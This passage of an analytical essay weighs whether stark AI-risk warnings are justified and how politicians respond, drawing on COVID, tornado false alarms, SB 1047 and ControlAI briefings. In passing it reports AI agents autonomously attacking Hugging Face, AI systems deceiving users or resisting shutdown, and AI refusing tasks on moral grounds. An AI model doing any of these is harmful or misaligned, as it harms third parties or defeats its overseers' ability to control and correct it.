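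The United States had fewer than ten confirmed cases that week, so Adams was right about the risk then. But infections that double every five days grow about 4,000-fold in two months, and people told the risk was low had little reason to prepare for April. The distinction between current and future risk also matters for AI, since Hubinger and Coxon say today's models pose little risk of extinction but fear what comes next.

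Fear of causing panic was one reason for the understatement. President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than flu. In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to "play it down" to avoid creating a panic. Coxon accuses senior people at AI companies of the same behaviour, but in Trump's case there are recordings. Nancy Messonnier, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, instead warned publicly on 25 February that the question was when, not whether, the virus would spread in the country, and that disruption to daily life might be severe. Schools were closing within three weeks.

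Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who helped write *AI 2027*, says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the media also called worry about the virus speculative and a distraction from current problems such as anti-Chinese racism. He doesn't name the outlets. Critics of extinction talk make a similar complaint.

The people who gave reassurance had some precedents to support them. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. The first SARS virus, in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. In January 2020, someone who relied on recent false alarms would have expected little to happen.

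### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Alexander disputes the argument that because some past fear, such as the fear of coffee, was groundless, the fear of AI is too. He replies that people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. To support their case with a list of groundless fears, sceptics would have to show that such fears are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody has counted both.

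He adds that an example is worth almost nothing if someone went looking for it to win an argument, and admits that his own side does this too. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. The story shows only that an eminent expert can be wrong, which was already well known.

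False alarms and ignored warnings would be difficult to count properly. A researcher would have to decide whether a bestseller, a memo and a single newspaper column each count as one warning, and how to classify disasters that people prevented. A careless researcher could count the 1970s warning about the ozone layer as a false alarm. Chemists said that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the layer, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

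Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be left to observe it. The failed predictions are therefore weak evidence about how close humanity came to extinction on any of those occasions. Doomsayers can still be judged on their predictions of famines and wars, because those events leave survivors who can check the forecasts. Someone who has been wrong about famines and wars deserves less trust about extinction.

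A different complaint is that people keep warning about AI and nothing happens. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, and no disaster followed. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) answers with a story about a patient who tries an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but it is. The same happens at 250 and 500. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies. Alexander argues that "this might happen now" isn't a failed prediction if the event doesn't happen.

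One good objection from readers of Astral Codex Ten is that each quiet period should lower the estimate at least a little. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, all equally likely. That person gives about a 1% chance (0.99 × 10/1,000) to the event happening in the last ten days and a 1% chance to it never happening. After 990 quiet days, only those two possibilities remain, so the person should think the chances are about even. By the same method, someone who starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years should be down to about 5% after five quiet years.

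The other objection is that Alexander assumes the disputed point in his examples. Every drug has some fatal dose, so the doctor was bound to be right eventually, but sceptics don't accept that AI has an equivalent threshold.

### What should AI be compared with?

People who say that fears about AI are like earlier panics have chosen a comparison class, a set of past events whose outcomes they use to judge a new one. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) choose "technopanics", which they define as intense public, political and academic responses to new media or technologies. They say the signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping regulation, and indifference to the downsides of that regulation. They worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that block useful inventions.

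Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors don't define a technopanic as a mistaken fear, and they grant that algorithms can pose real threats. So showing that a fear is a technopanic doesn't show that the technology is harmless. Their signs of a technopanic fit Ehrlich, who wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and don't fit Boisjoly. But they also fit the atomic scientists of 1946, whose main claims about the bomb held up well. The demand for sweeping rules is a particularly poor sign, because whether it is excessive depends on how large the danger is. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also say that existential risk gets most of the attention, but the counts of news articles contradict this.

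David Moschella prefers a different class. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, he rejects the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war in the extinction statement of May 2023, because pandemics start suddenly and bombs can go off at any time. He thinks AI is more like climate change, where harm builds up over decades and society adapts gradually. Each choice brings its own conclusion with it:

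| AI is like | Suggested by | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier technopanics | Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | The fear will look silly later |
| Climate change | ITIF | There is time to respond step by step |
| A shuttle launch | Price | Managers should listen to worried engineers |
| A species cleverer than its rivals | Astral Codex Ten | People could be displaced, as other apes were |

None of these classes is obviously correct. Price himself points out that Boisjoly had worked on the part he was worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear most. Moschella's comparison works only if AI's dangers arrive gradually, which Soares and Yudkowsky deny. So the class a person chooses mostly reflects what they already believe about AI.

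Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* tries to avoid relying on a list of old panics. It argues that claims of large near-term existential risk are implausible to begin with, that nobody has offered enough evidence for them, and that people should therefore keep their estimates low. This argument is more serious than a list because someone could answer it with evidence. Its weak point is the starting estimate, which people again have to base on something.

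The old cases better show what makes a warning checkable. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke. Feynman put a piece of O-ring material in a glass of iced water and showed that it lost its springiness. Ehrlich's prediction had a deadline, so people could check it once the date passed. Coxon's post gives a date but describes only what "could" happen, so the world's survival until 2031 wouldn't refute it. People who warn about AI could make their warnings easier to check by saying which abilities and incidents they expect first, and when.

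Vividness does little to distinguish accurate accounts from misleading ones. Ehrlich's vivid description of a taxi ride supported a false forecast, while Hersey's equally vivid account of Hiroshima was true. Boisjoly's plainly written memo was right, and the surgeon general's cheerful rhyme left people unprepared.

### Crying wolf

Even a justified warning might do harm if nothing happens and people stop listening. Weather forecasters have studied this "cry wolf" effect more than anyone, because they issue thousands of warnings and can count the false alarms. About three in four American tornado warnings are false.

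The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after accounting for other differences such as the tornado's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

Surveys of what people do are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Lost trust doesn't easily explain this, because people had little idea how many false alarms their county had had. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were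 slightly more likely to take shelter. A study of hurricane evacuations in the Carolinas in 1996 likewise found that earlier false alarms made little difference to who left.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no clear difference. People followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

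False alarms probably do some damage, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. People who stop trusting tornado sirens may regain that trust after seeing a real tornado, but nobody can regain trust in extinction warnings by seeing one come true. A tornado warning also expires within the hour, and heeding it means a short wait in the basement, while some people who warn about AI want to halt an industry.

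The finding about probabilities seems the most useful. A mild night doesn't prove a forecaster wrong if she said there was a 30% chance of ice, and people in the experiment apparently understood that. Hubinger also gave a probability, and if his estimate is close to 10%, by far the most likely outcome is that humanity will still be here in 2036 and many people will say he was wrong.

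## How do policymakers respond to stark warnings?

The evidence on how politicians respond to stark warnings about AI is mostly case reports about a single film, bill or campaign, often told by someone with a stake in the story. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can compare thousands of warnings. Two experiments have tested messages about AI on people in office, but neither message mentioned extinction.

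### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices got a story about AI, some got expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that the story raised engagement by 34% over the control group and the expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective.

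*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators were as interested in AI's social effects as in its economic ones. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. So a concrete story can get a politician's attention without mentioning China or the end of the world. But a click is a very small response, and the percentages are relative. If 10% of offices in the control group had responded (an invented figure), a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%.

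The preprint *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 local elected officials, about half of them surveyed in spring 2022 and the rest a year later. In a small experiment, the researchers asked some officials, chosen at random, to think about children born in their community today, who might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's effect on the country up to 2100, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The prompt raised the average rating by 0.12, which could be chance. The prompt was hardly a warning, so the result doesn't show how officials respond to one.

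In the survey, officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 55% to 74% that year, with the larger rise among Republicans. But the main analysis found no significant change in any of the specific effects officials expected AI to have. An alternative analysis, which estimated answers for people who had said "I don't know", found that the second group was more pessimistic overall. Officials may therefore become more willing to regulate a technology without first becoming much more afraid of it.

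The two survey waves had different respondents. ChatGPT came out between the waves, and the extinction statement of May 2023 appeared during the second, so nobody can attribute the rise to any one cause. Hatz and colleagues asked about surveillance, misinformation and war between great powers, but not about extinction. More than half of the officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

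A survey of national security professionals came closer to addressing the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), published six days before Coxon resigned, reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe "at or above" what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. That phrase includes both people who find the risk just acceptable and people who find it too high. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* adds that most of the 111 respondents expected something like artificial general intelligence within a few years. This fits the warm response Soares got from national security professionals. But the respondents included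 former under secretaries and retired officers, who can speak more freely than a politician facing an election.

### Films at Camp David

Four months before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts what followed in his book *Dark Territory*. A few days after the screening, in June 1983, Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

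Kaplan's account shows that the film prompted a good question. It is harder to establish that the film produced the directive, as people who retell the story often say. Experts had known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware, whom the film's writers consulted, had described it in a 1967 paper. As in 2026, the frightening story also coincided with a real incident. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

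The most frightening idea in *WarGames* is a computer that can launch missiles by itself, but Reagan's directive dealt with the less dramatic problem of outsiders getting into government systems. Reagan had asked someone who could find out which parts of the story were true, and that probably mattered more than the film's vividness.

The story about Joe Biden is weaker evidence. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful AI models share their safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that while at Camp David, Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried already, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

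The film may have added to Biden's worry, but nothing Reed said shows that it changed any part of the order. Some retellings say the film inspired the order, but Biden had already met the heads of AI companies in May, and on 21 July, nine days after the film opened, the White House announced that it was preparing an order. Reed also mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

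### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed J. D. Vance, who mentioned he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quotes Vance as saying he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

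Soares reports that some of his friends took this as a bad sign, since Vance seemed set on a suicidal race. Soares took it as a good sign, because Vance was discussing the real problem instead of treating AI as an ordinary industry. The interview supports both readings. It shows that Vance had read the scenario and treated a pause as an open question, but not what he would have said before reading it. At a summit in Paris three months earlier, he had announced that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, so his position may have shifted a little.

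*AI 2027* could also have strengthened his worry about China, which steals an American model in the story. The deadly ending was meant as an argument against racing, but a reader who already fears China can take the theft as a reason to race harder. Reagan similarly found support for his existing policy in *The Day After*.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued over a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

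People who disagree about stark language explain the veto in different ways:

- Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with teeth. He thinks that the message failed because it was too mild, so politicians mistook the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. As evidence he cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set America behind China, and Vance, who said that it would protect the biggest companies.
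- A friend of his who helped write the bill thinks that it was slightly too controversial already, and might have survived if the drafters had watered it down a little more.
- Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, say that the bill had a "distinctly alarmist" framing. They quote a description of its aim as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

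Soares calls the bill too timid because he compares its demands with human extinction, which he expects. Bareis and colleagues call the same bill alarmist because they compare its subject with the harms they think deserve attention now, such as the power of the largest technology companies. The bill's threshold of $500 million was far below extinction, and the bill included no estimate of how likely such harms were.

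The veto can't show whether Soares or his friend is right. An outcome favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. Soares would expect a timid bill to fail, and his friend would expect a controversial one to fail. If each of them would have put the chance of a veto at 70%, the veto leaves the odds between their explanations unchanged. Soares acknowledges this, writing that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

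The veto was also Newsom's decision alone. Cruz and Vance had no vote in California, so their remarks are weak evidence of why a Democratic governor refused to sign. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and so did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If those were his real reasons, neither timid nor alarming language was the main obstacle.

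A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It makes large AI developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it drops the requirements for audits and a way to shut models down. The passage of a weaker bill gives Soares's friend some support, but Wiener had weakened the demands more than the description of the danger. The new law still refers to "catastrophic risk", which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, and Newsom had by then received a report from experts he had appointed. Soares could answer that a law about publishing plans doesn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so passing it isn't success by his standard.

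His friend has since become less sure. The friend said the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. The friend still doubts that blunter language would have helped SB 1047, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published the most detailed record of how politicians respond to warnings about extinction. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed over 70 members of the British parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures by mid-May 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that 125 politicians, 93 of them at Westminster,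 had signed the campaign's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed after one.

Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come some other way, such as by email.

García Martínez's follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, reports that when ControlAI first showed the statement to politicians and their staff, they told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." More than 100 people had signed it by February 2026. Her account is good evidence that people will sign a statement containing the word, and that political staff can be badly wrong about this. It doesn't show that the word helped, because ControlAI never offered similar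 politicians a version without it.

Signatories also commit to less than the totals suggest. The statement's first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated that" reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is true whether or not a signatory agrees with them. The statement then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It gives no probability and doesn't describe anyone's death. One reader of García Martínez's post found the statement "a bit wordy and lacking punch". ControlAI has shown that politicians will sign a sober text that mentions extinction, but not that they respond well to graphic ones.

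García Martínez has several ideas about what persuades politicians, all of them based on her own impressions:

- It surprised them that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down, and that experts don't know how to prevent it.
- Party mattered less than personal background, such as a degree in computer science, experience with environmental problems or a child who works in technology.
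- They distrusted people who sounded like salesmen, and responded better to careful speakers who knew the subject.
- They wanted something to do. One stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier.

The last of these agrees with the research on efficacy.

### What the signatures show

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has won over about 45 parliamentarians a year. But supporting a specific bill is a different commitment from signing a four-sentence statement. The starting date is also unclear. lgonza counts sixteen months from December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024. The earlier date would reduce the pace from about eight signatures a month to six.

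This assessment comes from a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. The group discloses these ties and let ControlAI comment on a draft. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how the politicians who took a meeting differ from those who ignored the invitation. Politicians who already worry about AI are more likely to accept, and some of them might have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement.

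ControlAI could better test the effect of its briefings by drawing up a list of politicians and briefing a randomly chosen half of them first. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described a similar test with about 75 members of an American state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills unrelated to AI and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare legislators who had heard about a bill with similar ones who hadn't.

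The campaign has also reached Parliament. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and quoted the extinction statement of 2023. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), so his words aren't independent evidence that the message had spread. In March, MPs tabled an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but such private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

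Most of the signatories have no executive power. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. People can also sign for different reasons. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, says that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. She also wants superintelligence officially recognised as a threat, but a government could satisfy her wish for investment by joining the race that ControlAI hopes to stop.

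### Congress before the summer of 2026

A few American politicians were talking about extreme risks from AI before that year's hacking incidents. *What Washington says about AGI* describes an attempt to have the chatbot Claude collect and score public statements by members of Congress. Roughly 20 of the 535 seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and most of those who talked about AI were thinking about China. Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, according to an audio version published that January (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). The scores depend on how accurately Claude read the quotes, and politicians may say less in public than they believe.

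A House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). The members raised existential fears among many others, including chatbots handling confidential government data, fake pornography, and AI refusing on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

### After Coxon

When Coxon's post appeared in September, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and he promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He was already concerned about AI, so the post didn't change his mind, though it gave him something to quote and perhaps a larger audience. Common Dreams describes him as one of the few members of Congress who had consistently raised the alarm about AI, and he was among the 20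 or so whom Claude had identified in January. Hinton also briefed Congress, which shows that some members were willing to listen but not that they changed their minds.

In mid-September, President Trump called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and said that a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" was all the regulation that AI needed, Salon reports. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press.

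Trump may have signed the accord because the warnings moved him. He could equally have signed it because it let him respond without restricting anyone, since it leaves the companies to police themselves. The heads of several AI companies had also asked for a slower pace by then, and a president can agree with rich businessmen more easily than with an engineer who has just resigned.

### Warnings or incidents?

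OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so by September politicians were reacting to a real event as well as to frightening language. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects the new proposals in Congress mainly with the incidents. The dates rule out some explanations:

| Response | Date in 2026 | After news of the attack? | After Coxon's post? |
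|---|---|---|---|
| House roundtable turns to existential fears | 16 April | No | No |
| ControlAI reaches 125 signatures | 5 May | No | No |
| Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | By 30 July | Probably | No |
| Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions | September | Yes | At about the same time |
| Sanders promises a ban on superintelligence | September | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | 29 September | Yes | Yes |

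The roundtable and the signatures show that some politicians took extreme risks seriously without being prompted by either the attack or Coxon. The politicians' own words suggest that the later responses had different triggers. Hawley was investigating the attack, while Sanders cited what AI developers had admitted. But people often cite current news to justify something they already wanted to do.

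The attack doesn't seem to have brought ControlAI many new signatures. Ahmed gave the total as "more than 125" on 30 July, almost three months after it had reached 125. At the earlier pace, ControlAI would have gained about 20 more by then. But his figure may have been out of date, and Parliament had had only a couple of weeks to react. Berger complained to Ahmed that she had to scroll a long way through her news to find any report of the attack.

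Warnings can reach officials without an incident. The extinction statement came out in May 2023, when no AI agent had attacked anyone, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. But ChatGPT had astonished the public a few months before the statement. The Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021, and there is little sign that the statement changed it.

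The warnings and the incidents may also have depended on each other for their effect, so it may make little sense to ask which mattered more. In the Engagious dial tests, many listeners found warnings of catastrophe believable only after they had heard about the Hugging Face attack. Politicians may react in the same way. Researchers could test this by repeating the Schiffs' experiment with four emails: one describing the attack, one warning of extinction, one doing both and one doing neither. With 7,300 offices, each version would go to about 1,800.
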